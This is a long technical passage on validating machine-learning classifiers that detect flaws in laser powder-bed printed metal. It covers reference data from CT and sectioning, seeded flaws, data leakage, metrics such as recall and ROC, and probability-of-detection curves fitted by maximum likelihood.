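Suppose an unfamiliar pixel gets raw scores of −3 for printed metal, −2 for spatter and −4 for a flaw. The one-label formula (softmax) gives spatter 67%, because spatter has the highest of the three scores. The independent formula (sigmoid) gives 5%, 12% and 2%. All three are low, so the software can mark the pixel "unknown".

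But unfamiliar patterns do not always produce low scores. In a stainless-steel plate studied by Hyer and colleagues, a hollow formed where the blade had spread too little powder. The network correctly marked the incomplete spreading, but it also labelled the hollow as raised metal. In another build on the same model of printer, a network with little training missed problems that people found when they inspected the parts. An area with no "unknown" pixels may therefore still contain something the network was not trained to recognise.

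Manufacturers also need a rule for the unknown pixels. Counting them as sound metal may let real flaws through, and counting them as flaws can reject good parts because of a dirty lens. The safest rule is to treat those places as uninspected. For a NASA class A part, another method would then have to inspect them.

### Thresholds and clusters

Simpler models need far fewer labels. ISO's *Additive manufacturing of metals* (May 2026), a technical report issued jointly with ASTM, describes a workflow for finding lack-of-fusion flaws with a photodiode that collects light along the laser's path. The user prints parts with deliberate flaws, records the signal, uses the known flaws to set the detection limits, and then checks the results with CT scans. The report is guidance only, so following it does not qualify a system.

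The statistical version of this approach flags readings that differ from the normal average by more than a set limit. To illustrate the effect of the limit, suppose that readings from sound metal follow a bell curve and that a certain flaw raises the signal by four standard deviations.

| Limit, in standard deviations | False alarms per million sound readings | Chance that a reading over the flaw exceeds the limit |
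|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,700 | 84% |
| 4 | 63 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 16% |

No setting in the table gives both few false alarms and few misses. A better signal, or several readings combined, would be needed.

Clustering sorts readings into groups by similarity, without labels. The algorithm might use both the average of a short stretch of signal and how much it fluctuates. The user has to choose the number of groups. If there are too few, flaws may share a group with normal metal, and if there are too many, normal metal splits into groups that look suspicious. Deliberate flaws also help here, because the user can check which group they fall into. However, a deliberate gap in the laser's path may give a different signal from a spatter particle, so detecting the gap does not show that the method will detect spatter.

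Parikh and colleagues applied a threshold to optical tomography of Ti-6Al-4V, setting a band 10% either side of each layer's average grey value across all 142 specimens. In one specimen, layer 234 fell outside the band, the melt-pool signal was also unusual there, and examination revealed porosity. This single confirmed case is little evidence of how many flaws the band would miss.

The averaging limits what the band can detect. In a specimen 10 mm across, a spot 300 µm wide covers about 0.09% of the area. If the spot were twice as bright as its surroundings, the average would rise by only 0.09%, far too little to leave the band. The method is better suited to problems that affect much of a layer. The band's limits also apply to only one machine, and Parikh and colleagues say they must be set again after a change to that machine.

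### Models that learn only normal images

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. Training on normal images alone teaches it to rebuild those well. Faced with something unusual, it tends to produce a more normal-looking version, and the difference between input and output reveals the anomaly. For an image with *n* pixels, the usual anomaly score is the mean squared error:

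E = (1/n) · Σ (x_i − x̂_i)²

Here x_i is a pixel's original value and x̂_i is its reconstructed value. *Anomaly Detection in Automated Fibre Placement* (2023), a study of composite manufacturing, computes the score for small windows across the image to produce a map of suspicious areas.

Training a network to reconstruct images of normal layers is attractive for metal printing because normal layers are plentiful and large flaws are rare. However, a high anomaly score means only that something is unusual. It does not identify the type of flaw, and a harmless change in lighting could score higher than a small void. If the "normal" training images contain undetected flaws, the network may also learn to reconstruct those.

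*An Encoder-Decoder Based Approach for Anomaly Detection with Application in Additive Manufacturing* (2019) tested a related model on a laser powder-bed printer by changing the laser power in five layers. It set the limit at the highest score from any normal training layer, which guaranteed no false alarms on those layers. The model found more than 90% of the affected lines in the two layers with the largest power changes but did much worse in the two with the smallest. Because a limit set this way depends on one extreme score, adding more normal layers can raise the limit but never lower it, and every increase makes small faults harder to find.

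### Networks that read scans of the finished part

Networks that analyze CT scans work with images of the final metal. *XCT-SAM* (Hasan, Rahaman and colleagues, 2026), from West Virginia University, adapts the Segment Anything Model, a large network trained on ordinary photographs. Less than 1% of the model's parameters were retrained, first on images of alloy microstructure and then on simulated CT scans of printed metal. The system uses separate networks for pores and inclusions, which are particles of foreign material, because earlier attempts to learn both at once had done poorly on the rarer kind.

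The usual score for this task is intersection over union:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of flaw pixels correctly marked, FP the number of sound pixels wrongly marked and FN the number of flaw pixels missed. The network scored 0.32 for pores on simulated scans unlike its training data, and 0.58 on real scans of cobalt-chrome. These scores do not directly measure how many flaws the network missed. If it finds a pore 4 pixels square but marks it one pixel to the side, the score is only 0.6.

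Developers can also shift the balance between errors during training. Hasan and colleagues tried a training formula that weights false positives and false negatives differently, so that a missed pixel can count more than a false one. For inclusions, the score was 0.35 with this formula, compared with 0.22 with a standard one. The formula they chose concentrates on difficult pixels and reached 0.36.

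The results have limits for safety-critical parts. The reference for the cobalt-chrome scans came from a grey-level threshold, not from sectioning the metal, so a network would be scored lower for finding a thin void that was too faint for the threshold. The network also processes each slice separately, so it cannot use neighbouring slices to confirm a faint void. It became less reliable under severe changes in noise and contrast.

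CT networks and in-process models tend to fail in different ways. A CT network's false alarms come largely from noise and from streaks that dense metal causes in the scan, and it misses flaws with too little contrast. In-process models raise false alarms over disturbances that later healed, and they miss cracks that opened after printing. Large parts also reduce CT resolution. When Snow and colleagues scanned an Inconel 718 engine component more than 200 mm wide, the CT voxels grew to about 125 µm, compared with 17 µm for small test specimens, while the cameras in the printer recorded both at the same resolution.

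Machine learning can also be used in a CT inspection before the flaw-finding stage. Snow and colleagues used another network to reconstruct scans from about a tenth of the usual X-ray views. That saves scanning time, but the reconstruction network could blur or remove a small flaw before the classifier receives the image, so a detection test has to cover both the reconstruction and the classifier.

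### From pixels to a decision on the part

Going from a map of labelled pixels to a decision on whether to accept a part takes several steps, and each affects the balance between missed flaws and false alarms.

The first choice is how confident the network must be before a pixel counts as a flaw. The 2024 paper *Estimating Pore Location of PBF-LB/M Processes with Segmentation Models* leaves this choice open by training networks to output the probability of a pore at each pixel instead of a fixed label. Lowering the cut-off from 50% to 20%, for example, catches more faint flaws but also marks more sound metal as flawed.

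Software then groups neighbouring flaw pixels into single objects and measures their size. For example, three 150 µm voids in a row with 50 µm gaps would each pass a 300 µm limit if measured separately, but would fail if merged into one 550 µm object. Snow and colleagues found that several small flaws often belonged to one larger structure under a single spatter particle, which supports merging. However, merging flaws that are too far apart would cause parts with scattered, harmless pores to be rejected.

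A persistence rule keeps only objects that appear in more than one layer. Snow and colleagues used one and noted that it reduced false detections but also made their hit rate more conservative. In an invented example, each layer's image has 5 million pixels and 0.1% of sound pixels give a false alarm, which makes about 5,000 false pixels per layer. If errors in successive layers are unrelated, requiring the same pixel to be marked in two successive layers leaves about 5 false pixels, but it also lowers the chance of detecting a real flaw from 80% to 64%.

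In practice the errors are often related. An overheated corner can stay bright for many layers, and near-infrared images carry traces of earlier disturbances. The rule would then remove fewer false alarms than the calculation suggests, and would still discard a flat void that shows in only one layer. Flat lack-of-fusion voids are among the most harmful defects, so a persistence rule needs a separate test on them.

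Another approach predicts the metal's strength without detecting individual flaws. Scime and colleagues divided stainless-steel builds into blocks of about 1 mm³ and trained a small network on 6,299 tensile tests. Using sensor data and part geometry reduced the error in predicted strength by 61% compared with estimates that used no in-process information. However, tensile strength is a weak predictor of fatigue performance, so the result does not show that the method could be used to accept parts that vibrate in service.

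The last step compares each remaining object with the limit for its location. An object over the limit may lead to rejection or closer inspection, so the system is practical only if false alarms are rare. In a part with 3,300 layers, one false object per hundred layers would add up to 33, and almost every part would need another inspection. To average one false object per ten parts, the system could raise only one in about 33,000 layers. Engineers can reach that rate by tightening the cut-off or the persistence rule, but they then have to measure again how well the system detects flaws of the critical size.

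## Building the reference data

To measure how well a classifier finds flaws of the critical size, engineers compare its output with reference data, an independent record of where the flaws are. Any error in that record distorts the result. Suppose a test block contains 100 flaws and a CT scan, used as the reference, shows 60 of them. The classifier reports 54 of those 60, plus 6 of the 40 that the scan missed. Engineers who trust the scan will calculate a detection rate of 90%, when the true rate is 60%. They will also count the other 6 correct detections as false alarms.

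The error grows when the classifier and the reference miss the same defects. If CT supplies the labels for both training and testing, a void that CT cannot detect will be labeled sound metal, and the classifier's failure to flag it will count as correct.

### Where the record comes from

| Source | Finest detail | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | Voxels of about 3 µm on a 3 mm sample, about 80 to 125 µm on large nickel-alloy parts | Hours per scan, and the part survives | Thin, flat voids and tight cracks |
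| Serial sectioning | About 1 µm in each image | Days to weeks per millimetre of depth, and the sample is gone | Everything outside the small volume examined |
| Single polished sections (metallography) | 1 to 4 µm | Hours per plane, and the part is cut | Nearly every flaw that the plane does not cross |
| Fracture surfaces | Below 1 µm in an electron microscope | One load test per specimen | Every flaw the crack did not run through |

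CT is the usual choice because it scans the whole part without damaging it. Sundar, Snow and colleagues (2021), in *Flaw Identification in Additively Manufactured Parts Using X-ray Computed Tomography*, compared CT with automated serial sectioning, in which a machine repeatedly polishes away a thin slice and photographs the surface. At their scan settings, CT detected only 15.7% of the flaws found by sectioning.

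Voxel size does not fully explain such losses. Baig, Jam and colleagues (2025), in *Non-destructive detection of critical defects in additive manufacturing*, scanned the same piece of an aluminium alloy, AlSi10Mg, at diameters of 10, 6 and 3 mm and at three resolutions. They measured each flaw by the square root of its area, as Murakami's formula does. At 10.8 µm voxels, the scan of the 10 mm bar detected a nearly round pore of 38 µm but missed a lack-of-fusion flaw of 95 µm, because the flaw's thin webs broke up in the scan into specks too small to count. The scan often detected larger lack-of-fusion flaws but showed only their bulky cores, so they looked smaller than they were. Joining specks that lay close together improved the size estimates, though it made some flaws look too large.

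Software also has to decide which grey voxels are void. Spaeth, Frankforter and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Segmentation-Induced Deviations of Porosity Metrics*, applied several segmentation methods to scans of Ti-6Al-4V and warn that the choice of method can affect fatigue predictions. Jolley, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of Internal Porosity in AM Ti64 Using X-Ray Computed Tomography*, examined one sample of the alloy with four CT systems and two analysis workflows, using sectioning as the benchmark, to show how much the results depend on the equipment. A statement that "CT found no flaws" therefore means little unless it also gives the scanner, voxel size and software settings.

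Serial sectioning gives the most accurate reference data. When NASA sectioned a printed sample of JBK-75, an iron-nickel alloy, it found small cracks around large lack-of-fusion flaws. Nondestructive inspection had detected the large flaws but not the cracks. Sectioning is slow, however, and a machine can take two weeks to work through one millimetre of a 10 mm titanium bar. The section images also need interpreting. *Defect And Damage Characterization Of Additively Manufactured Titanium Alloy Ti-5553*, by Massey, Miers and colleagues, reports that simple brightness thresholds worked poorly, partly because the images were unevenly lit.

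A single polished section is much cheaper but samples very little of the material. A plane through a 10 mm cube has a 1% chance of crossing a given 100 µm pore, and if it does, it will usually cut the pore off-centre and make it look too small. Preparation can also remove flaws. Redford, Fox and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding next-layer effects of defects in laser powder bed fusion* that polishing typically removes 100 to 300 µm, which is large relative to the flaws they were looking for.

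Fracture surfaces show which flaw broke the specimen, so they are a good check on whether the classifier reports harmful flaws. They cannot give a false-alarm rate, and a detection rate based on them would cover only the worst flaws.

### NASA's seeded-flaw study

The unfused patches described earlier come from a study at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, in which Duquette and colleagues compared three records of the same metal. They printed the iron-nickel alloy HR-1 with settings meant for the nickel alloy Inconel 718. Each test cylinder was about 12 mm across and 25 mm tall and held 36 seeded (deliberately made) flaws, six on each of six levels. The flaws were discs 0.13 to 0.76 mm across and two to seven layers thick, at about 40 µm per layer. In one type of cylinder, the laser skipped the discs and left loose powder. In a second type, it scanned them at 75% of normal power to imitate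 lack of fusion, and in a third, at 125% to create keyhole pores.

Optical tomography showed every skipped disc going in as designed. The table sets CT's results for the finished metal beside the sectioning counts given earlier:

| Thickness of seeded flaw | Found by sectioning | Found by CT |
|---|---|---|
| 80 µm (2 layers) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| 120 µm (3 layers) | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| 160 µm (4 layers) | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
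| 200 µm (5 layers) | 7 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| 240 µm (6 layers) | 7 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| 280 µm (7 layers) | 9 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

CT found one of the 27 flaws that sectioning confirmed. Burke and colleagues, who appear to describe the same build, report that CT found none, but by either count it missed nearly all of them.

A classifier that flagged all 54 places would be wrong at half of them when scored against sectioning, but at 53 of them when scored against CT. A network trained on the CT labels would learn to ignore 26 real flaws.

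The table counts 54 flaws, more than one cylinder holds, so it must combine several cylinders. It is unclear from the presentation whether these include the 75% and 125% types. In the cylinder with skipped discs, only one or two of the six flaws survived on each sectioned level, so skipped patches may survive less often than the totals suggest. The team's second build uses HR-1's own settings and flaws 320 to 560 µm thick, partly to check whether CT can find thicker flaws.

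In a master's thesis, *Assessing flaw detection capability of laser powder bed fusion in situ monitoring*, Lanigan (2022) also compared seeded voids with sectioning and found that monitoring detected voids too small for CT to detect. A CT reference would have counted those correct detections as false alarms. ISO's photodiode workflow relies on CT for validation, so anyone who follows it should section some of the places where the sensor and the CT scan disagree.

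### Healing

The thinnest flaws disappeared because later layers remelted them, a process called healing. After the laser skips a patch, the blade spreads fresh powder over the loose powder already there, and on the next pass the melt pool may reach through both to the solid metal below and close the gap. If the gap is several layers thick, the melt pool reaches only part of the way down and leaves a void underneath.

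The thickest gap that can heal depends on the depth of the melt pool, which varies with the alloy and the print settings. The limits for HR-1 printed with Inconel 718 settings therefore do not carry over to Ti-6Al-4V.

The surface can recover even faster than the metal below. Redford and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built nickel alloy 625 over open holes of 0.35 and 1 mm. The dip above the smaller hole was 80 µm deep after one layer and 12 µm after four. The dip above the larger hole shrank from about 250 to 60 µm. A height sensor would have had only a few layers to detect the smaller hole.

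A sensor can correctly detect a disturbance during the build even if the resulting flaw later heals. The reference data therefore need two labels for each location, one for whether a disturbance occurred during the build and one for whether a flaw remains. The first is used for process control and the second for part acceptance. The second label must also indicate whether it describes the metal before or after hot isostatic pressing.

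### Aligning sensor data with the scan

CT labels are useful only if the engineer can find the same spot in the sensor data. Software corrects the layer images for the camera's angle, rotates and shifts the CT volume to match, works out which layer each CT slice belongs to, and accounts for the part shrinking and bending as it cooled. Each step adds some error.

Height is easy to get wrong when matching scan labels to layer images. If a 50 mm part shrinks by 0.2%, its top ends up 100 µm too low, which is two and a half 40 µm layers. A label from the scan would then be matched to an image taken before or after the event that caused the flaw.

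Bonato, Zanini and Carmignato (2024), in *Prediction of spatter-related defects in metal laser powder bed fusion*, designed their build plate to help align camera images with CT scans. They printed Ti-6Al-4V and a tool steel on removable inserts. Holes in the plate gave known positions for correcting the camera images, and a flat face and a notch on each insert fixed the position of the CT scan. They then modelled shrinkage and local distortion. With this method, pores more than 50 µm across can be matched to the right place in the images with a probability above 90%. Some error remained, partly because particles that stick up from the powder appear slightly shifted in images taken from the side.

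Sectioning also needs reference points. For *Correlative X-ray Computed Tomography and Optical Microscopy Serial Sectioning Data* (2024), a Ti-6Al-4V dataset, researchers glued titanium ball bearings to the sample to line up the CT scans with the section images.

Cutting a part open can spoil the alignment. Snow and colleagues cut two sections out of their large Inconel 718 component to scan them at a finer resolution. One section bent after cutting, even though the metal had been stress-relieved, and the team left the distorted regions out of the labelling. Leaving them out is sensible for training data, but in a test those regions should count as untested.

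### What counts as a hit

Because alignment is never exact, validation needs a limit on how far a reported flaw can lie from a real one and still count as a detection. Snow and colleagues allowed 250 µm, about 100 µm for alignment error and the other 150 µm for the distance over which a spatter particle can affect the melt pool. Baig and colleagues compared coarser scans with finer ones and counted a hit if the coarser scan showed anything inside the box enclosing the real flaw. That rule is strict for a small round pore but lenient for a sprawling lack-of-fusion flaw.

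A looser distance always gives a detection rate at least as high. Suppose a layer contains ten flaws, and the nearest reports lie 40, 70, 90, 130, 180, 220, 240, 310, 420 and 900 µm away from them. The last column of the table shows how many flaws would match by pure luck if the classifier scattered one mark per square millimetre at random. For *n* marks per square millimetre and a matching distance *r* in millimetres, the chance is:

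p = 1 − exp(−n · π · r²)

| Matching distance | Flaws counted as found | Chance of a match with random marks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 µm | 3 of 10 | 3% |
| 250 µm | 7 of 10 | 18% |
| 500 µm | 9 of 10 | 54% |

The classifier is the same in every row. With a matching distance of 500 µm, even randomly placed marks would match more than half of the flaws. A distance that is too short is also misleading, because a correct report just outside it counts as both a missed flaw and a false alarm.

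Engineers should set the matching distance from the measured alignment error before they see any results. They can estimate the share of chance matches by shifting the classifier's whole map sideways by several millimetres and scoring it again, since any remaining matches are coincidental. They also need a rule for a report that lies near several flaws. If it may match all of them, one large mark near a cluster of five small voids could count as five hits.

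Some regions may have no usable reference. In their later analysis, Snow and colleagues counted only flaws at least 1 mm below the surface, because the rough skin of a printed part produces false flaws in CT. But fatigue cracks tend to start near the surface. If the final part keeps that skin, or machining removes less than 1 mm, a test with this cutoff doesn't measure detection in the zone where a missed flaw would do the most harm.

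### Seeded and natural flaws

Well-made parts contain few large flaws. In the earlier hypothetical risk calculation, one part in 500 had a 300 µm flaw, so collecting 60 such flaws would take about 30,000 parts. When Snow and colleagues printed Inconel 718 with ordinary settings, the first scans showed too few flaws to train on. Seeding flaws produces enough of them and lets the engineer choose the size and position of each.

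A seeded flaw may not produce the same sensor signal as spatter. A gap left in the laser's path, for example, stays almost dark, while a spatter particle often glows. Seeded flaws may also have neat edges and sit on a regular grid, unlike natural flaws.

Seeding can also create other flaws. In the nickel alloy 625 samples, CT showed extra pores clustered around the deliberate holes, and from the scans alone Redford and colleagues could have attributed them to the holes. Polished sections showed that they were keyhole pores, formed because the first of the two laser passes that outline an edge put in too much energy. A classifier that responded to those pores would be scored as having found the hole.

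A compromise is to provoke natural flaws. Both the Oak Ridge team and Bonato and colleagues printed sacrificial blocks that threw spatter towards the test parts and reduced the gas flow that normally clears it away. The flaws form as they naturally would, but far more often. Most still have the same cause, so a test on them gives little evidence about flaws with other causes, such as a damaged powder blade.

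Making flaws common in the test set also distorts the false-alarm figures. Bonato and colleagues trained and tested on equal numbers of flawed and sound regions. Suppose a classifier finds 85% of flawed regions and wrongly flags 15% of sound ones. On a balanced test set, 85% of its alarms are correct. If only one region in 1,000 is flawed, 100,000 regions contain 100 flaws. The classifier finds 85 of them and raises almost 15,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. The test set needs a realistic amount of sound metal, including harmless spatter and healed gaps, or the false-alarm rate will not mean much.

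### Keeping test data out of training

A classifier can score well by recognising data it was trained on, a problem called data leakage. This is easy to cause by accident with printing data because neighbouring images are so alike. For example, a flaw 200 µm tall spans five layers of 40 µm. If software randomly assigns 80% of the layers to training and 20% to testing, and one of the five falls into the test set, there is a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) that the network has trained on the same flaw in at least one of the other four.

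Splitting by pixel is worse, since two halves of the same spatter mark can end up on opposite sides. Splitting by layer helps only if the training and test layers are far apart. Snow and colleagues used 12 labelled layers for training and 4 for testing. Their network also takes the layers directly above and below as input, so a test layer next to a training layer would share some of its input images. Bonato and colleagues split small regions 80/20 across all eight samples, so training and test data came from the same parts. Their figures are useful for comparing methods but probably overstate performance on a new build.

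Even separate images may not be independent. *Machine Learning Modeling for Real-Time Melt Pool Monitoring* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.945 for a model tested on 240 melt-pool images. The F1 score combines missed flaws and false alarms into one number, with a maximum of 1. All 1,200 images in the study came from one session on one machine with nickel alloy 625, and the study split them into training and test data only once. The paper advises caution about applying the result to other machines and materials.

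Navaratna, Thawari and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Semi-Automated Material Microstructure Analysis Using Deep Learning*, handled this better by keeping back 30 separate images for the final test. The patches they used to monitor training overlap heavily with the training patches, though. They cut 500 patches from each training photograph of polished metal and used a fifth of them for monitoring. In a photograph of three million pixels, 500 patches of the size they used would cover each spot about eleven times.

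The split between training and test data should match the claim made for the classifier. If it will be used on future builds, whole builds must be kept out of training, because every part in a build shares the same powder, gas flow, camera position and lens dirt. Holding back only some parts from a build makes the test easier than classifying parts from a new build.

A team can also cause leakage by checking the test result, adjusting the alarm threshold and testing again on the same data, because the test set has then been used for training.

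### Putting a test set together

A defensible test set can follow this order:

1. **Define the claim in writing.** State the alloy, machine, settings, flaw types and range of flaw sizes around the critical initial flaw size, and whether the reference describes the metal before or after hot isostatic pressing.
2. **Print separate test builds.** Use several builds, on different days and, if production will vary them, with different powder batches. The developers should not see the data.
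3. **Mix the flaws.** Seed them by more than one method, at irregular positions and at sizes above and below the critical one, including near the surface. Add flaws provoked by spatter, and leave plenty of sound metal. The number of flaws needed depends on the detection statistics.
4. **Build in reference marks.** Keep some of them out of the alignment so that they can measure its error afterwards.
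5. **Scan first, then cut.** Scan every test part at the finest practical resolution. Then section all the places where the classifier and the scan disagree, if there are few enough, and a random sample of the places where both report nothing. Only that random sample can reveal flaws that both missed. Lanigan treats this kind of separate check on the flaws as a necessary part of any detection study for in-process monitoring, even though it makes the study destructive.
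6. **Label without the classifier's help.** Navaratna and colleagues cut labelling time by about 65% by having experts correct a model's suggestions. That is a good way to make training data, but in a test set it risks copying the model's misses into the reference. Two people should label a shared portion independently, so that the team knows how often experts disagree.
7. **Fix the scoring rules.** Record the matching distance, the rule for clusters and the regions that have no reliable reference.
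8. **Freeze the classifier and run it once.** Freeze the threshold and the clean-up rules along with the network. If the result leads to any change in them, the next test needs new builds.

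## Measuring detection reliability

Engineers can use reference data to count the real flaws the classifier finds and the flaws it reports in sound metal. They then have to choose a metric to summarise these counts, and some of the most common metrics give a classifier a higher score for missing flaws.

### Accuracy, recall and precision

Suppose a test covers 100,000 small regions of metal, of which 100 contain a flaw. The table compares two hypothetical classifiers with a program that never reports a flaw.

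| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Program that reports nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Missed flaws | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| False alarms | 999 | 10 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 98.99% | 99.90% | 99.90% |

The earlier 1,000-region example showed that accuracy is a poor guide when flaws are rare. It can also rank two classifiers in the wrong order. Here B has higher accuracy than A and the same accuracy as the program that does nothing, although B misses 90 of the 100 flaws.

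Three other measures separate the two kinds of error:

- recall = flaws found / all flaws
- false-alarm rate = false alarms / all sound regions
- precision = flaws found / all reports

Recall, which inspectors call the probability of detection, is 90% for classifier A and 10% for classifier B. Precision is 8% for A and 50% for B, and the F1 score is 0.15 for A and 0.17 for B, so both of these measures favour B.

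Precision also depends on how common flaws are in the test, as the earlier example of a balanced test set showed. For this reason, de Winton, Cegla and Hooper (2021), in *A method for objectively evaluating the defect detection performance of in-situ monitoring*, recommend reporting recall and the false-alarm rate. Recall is calculated only from flawed cases and the false-alarm rate only from sound ones, so neither depends on the mix of the two in the test.

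### The receiver operating curve

Lowering a classifier's threshold, the score at which it reports a flaw, raises both recall and the false-alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen flawed region scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing gives a diagonal line with an area of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives a curve through the top left corner with an area of 1.

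When flaws are rare, only the far left of the ROC curve is usable. Classifier A's 999 false alarms correspond to a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the range from 0 to 1% takes up a hundredth of the horizontal axis. Two classifiers with the same area under the curve can differ greatly in that range.

The curve also does not account for flaw size. In de Winton and colleagues' tests on stainless steel, a model that combined several melt-pool measurements had an area under the curve of 0.98 for distinguishing cylinders with at least 0.5% porosity from denser ones. But at a 10% false-alarm rate, it had less than a 50% chance of detecting porosity of exactly 0.5%. The area was high largely because cylinders with porosity far above 0.5% were easy to recognise.

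The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), better known as MIL-HDBK-1823A, is the usual reference for measuring detection. It advises against ROC curves for inspection because they leave out both flaw size and how common flaws are. The handbook is guidance, not a requirement, and the Department of Defense confirmed it as current in 2018.

### Pixels, flaws or parts

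A recall figure is hard to interpret unless it is clear whether it counts pixels, flaws or parts. Suppose ten parts each contain one flaw. One flaw covers 900 pixels and the other nine cover 10 pixels each. A network that marks the big flaw perfectly and misses the rest finds 900 of 990 flaw pixels, for a pixel recall of 91%. Its recall is 10% by flaw and 10% by part. If all ten flaws were in the same part, its recall by part would be 100%.

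Detection tests should count results by flaw, because fatigue calculations depend on whether the inspection caught a flaw of a given size. The handbook allows only one result per flaw, however many pixels respond to it. For images, it suggests combining a neighbourhood of pixels into one number, such as by averaging the three brightest, because a single-pixel rule raises too many false alarms.

False alarms are better counted per part, because parts are what the manufacturer has to scrap or re-examine. A false-alarm rate that looks tiny per region or per layer can still affect almost every part.

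The reference data can also limit how small a unit a test can evaluate. De Winton and colleagues measured one porosity value for each cylinder, so they could test how well the sensor data indicated a cylinder's porosity, but not whether the sensors could detect a single pore.

### The probability-of-detection curve

Large flaws are easier to find than small ones, so the handbook describes detection as a curve of detection probability against flaw size. The handbook's stated aim is to establish the largest flaw the inspection can miss, rather than the smallest it can find.

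Early studies sorted flaws into size bands and calculated the share detected in each. Bands narrow enough to show the effect of size contain too few flaws to give a reliable share. Fitting one smooth curve to all the flaws uses the data better.

For hit-or-miss data, each flaw has a size *a* and an outcome, found or missed. A straight line cannot describe a probability, because it would run below 0 and above 1. The odds of detection, POD / (1 − POD), can take any positive value, and their logarithm can take any value at all. The log-odds model therefore draws the straight line there:

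ln[POD(a) / (1 − POD(a))] = b0 + b1 · ln a

Solving for POD gives an S-shaped curve:

POD(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b0 + b1 · ln a)))

The slope b1 sets how sharply detection improves with size. The size found half the time is a50 = exp(−b0 / b1). At 90% detection the odds are 9 to 1, and ln 9 is 2.197, so:

a90 = exp((2.197 − b0) / b1)

Software chooses b0 and b1 by maximum likelihood, which means picking the values that make the observed hits and misses most probable. With y = 1 for a flaw that the classifier found and y = 0 for one that it missed, it maximises this sum over all the flaws:

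ln L = Σ [y · ln POD(a) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − POD(a))]

### A worked example

An invented test has 60 flaws, ten at each of six sizes.

| Flaw size | Found | Fitted POD |
|---|---|---|
| 100 µm | 0 of 10 | 2% |
| 150 µm | 1 of 10 | 9% |
| 225 µm | 4 of 10 | 32% |
| 338 µm | 6 of 10 | 68% |
| 506 µm | 9 of 10 | 91% |
| 759 µm | 10 of 10 | 98% |

The best fit is b0 = −21.18 and b1 = 3.77, with sizes in micrometres. This gives an a50 of about 275 µm and an a90 of about 490 µm.

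The a90 is only a best estimate, and the true value is about as likely to be above it as below. To get a90/95, the software tries other pairs of b0 and b1, keeps those that fit the data almost as well as the best pair, and takes the largest a90 among them. If the 95% applies to a90 alone, it keeps pairs whose ln L is within 1.35 of the maximum, which here gives an a90/95 of about 710 µm.

The handbook describes a more cautious version, in which the surviving range should contain both the true b0 and the true b1 in 95% of experiments. This version allows a fall of 3.0, which raises a90/95 to about 910 µm, larger than any flaw in the test. Anyone who quotes an a90/95 should therefore say how they calculated it.

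If the part required detection at 650 µm, this classifier would fail because its upper confidence bound is 710 µm, even though its best estimate is 490 µm. Testing 120 flaws with the same proportions found would lower the bound to about 620 µm, and the classifier would pass. It would still be far from adequate for the highly stressed titanium region discussed earlier, which could tolerate a void only about 80 µm across.

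The handbook sets a minimum of 60 flaws for hit-or-miss data, states that 120 give a significantly more precise result, and calls for at least three times as many sound locations as flawed ones. Annis and Gandossi (2012) explain in *Influence of Sample Size and Other Factors on Hit/Miss Probability of Detection*, a report for Europe's nuclear inspection network, that with fewer than 60 flaws the fitting may not converge and the confidence bounds can become very wide. The curve may even slope downwards, as if larger flaws were harder to find. However, according to AFGROW's *Sample Size Requirements*, part of a guide to crack-growth analysis, the cost of making and measuring specimens usually determines the size of a test.

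Choosing flaw sizes well can partly make up for having few flaws. Flaws that the classifier always finds or always misses add little information, and test makers tend to include too many large flaws because small ones are hard to make. Spacing the sizes evenly on a linear scale, which the handbook now prefers to logarithmic spacing, puts more flaws near a90. The invented test used logarithmic spacing only to keep the arithmetic simple.

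Some systems report a signal that grows with flaw size. For these, the handbook's method fits the signal against size, which needs only 40 flaws and gives a detection curve for any threshold. A classifier's score could serve as the signal, but only if it rises linearly with size or the logarithm of size and scatters evenly around that line. Scores between 0 and 1 bunch up at both ends, so they often need a transformation to meet these conditions.

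### Where the curve breaks down

The model assumes that the test flaws resemble those in real parts, that their measured sizes are correct, that detection outcomes are independent, and that the probability of detection rises from near 0 to near 1 as flaws grow. All of these assumptions can fail for printed metal.

Clustered flaws violate the assumption that test results are independent. Suppose the 60 flaws lie in ten groups of six, each group under one spatter particle. If the classifier always finds or misses a whole group together, the test contains ten independent results, not 60. When the outcomes in a group are only partly related, a common approximation is to divide the number of flaws by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the group size and ρ the correlation. With six per group and a correlation of 0.5, the 60 flaws are worth about 17 independent ones. Fitting software that treats all 60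 as independent puts the confidence bound far too close to the estimate. Engineers can count each group as one flaw, or repeat the fit many times on randomly drawn groups and see how much a90 varies.

Inspecting the same flaws again does not help either. The handbook compares this to asking five people the colour of one apple to find out how many apples in a barrel are red. A frozen classifier will normally return the same answers for the same images.

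Builds and machines also differ. In one of the handbook's examples, an analyst pooled inspections of four engine discs and got an a90/95 of 132 thousandths of an inch (3.4 mm), though the four separate curves barely fitted within the pooled bounds. When the analysis allowed for differences between discs, a90/95 rose to 788 thousandths (20 mm). A manufacturer needs a figure that covers the next inspection, and the pooled one described only the average of those four. The equivalent for a printing classifier is to test it on several builds and fit a model that lets the detection curve vary between them.

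A curve can also level off below 1. If a sensor fault or an awkward part shape hides 12% of flaws whatever their size, detection never exceeds 88% and no a90 exists. The standard model will still return one, because it forces the curve up to 1. Adding a ceiling *c* fixes the formula:

POD(a) = c / (1 + exp(−(b0 + b1 · ln a)))

A test needs many large flaws to reveal a ceiling on the detection rate. If the true ceiling is 88%, a classifier would still find all the large flaws in about one out of five tests with 12 such flaws each. Engineers should therefore examine every missed large flaw individually, even if the fitted curve looks good.

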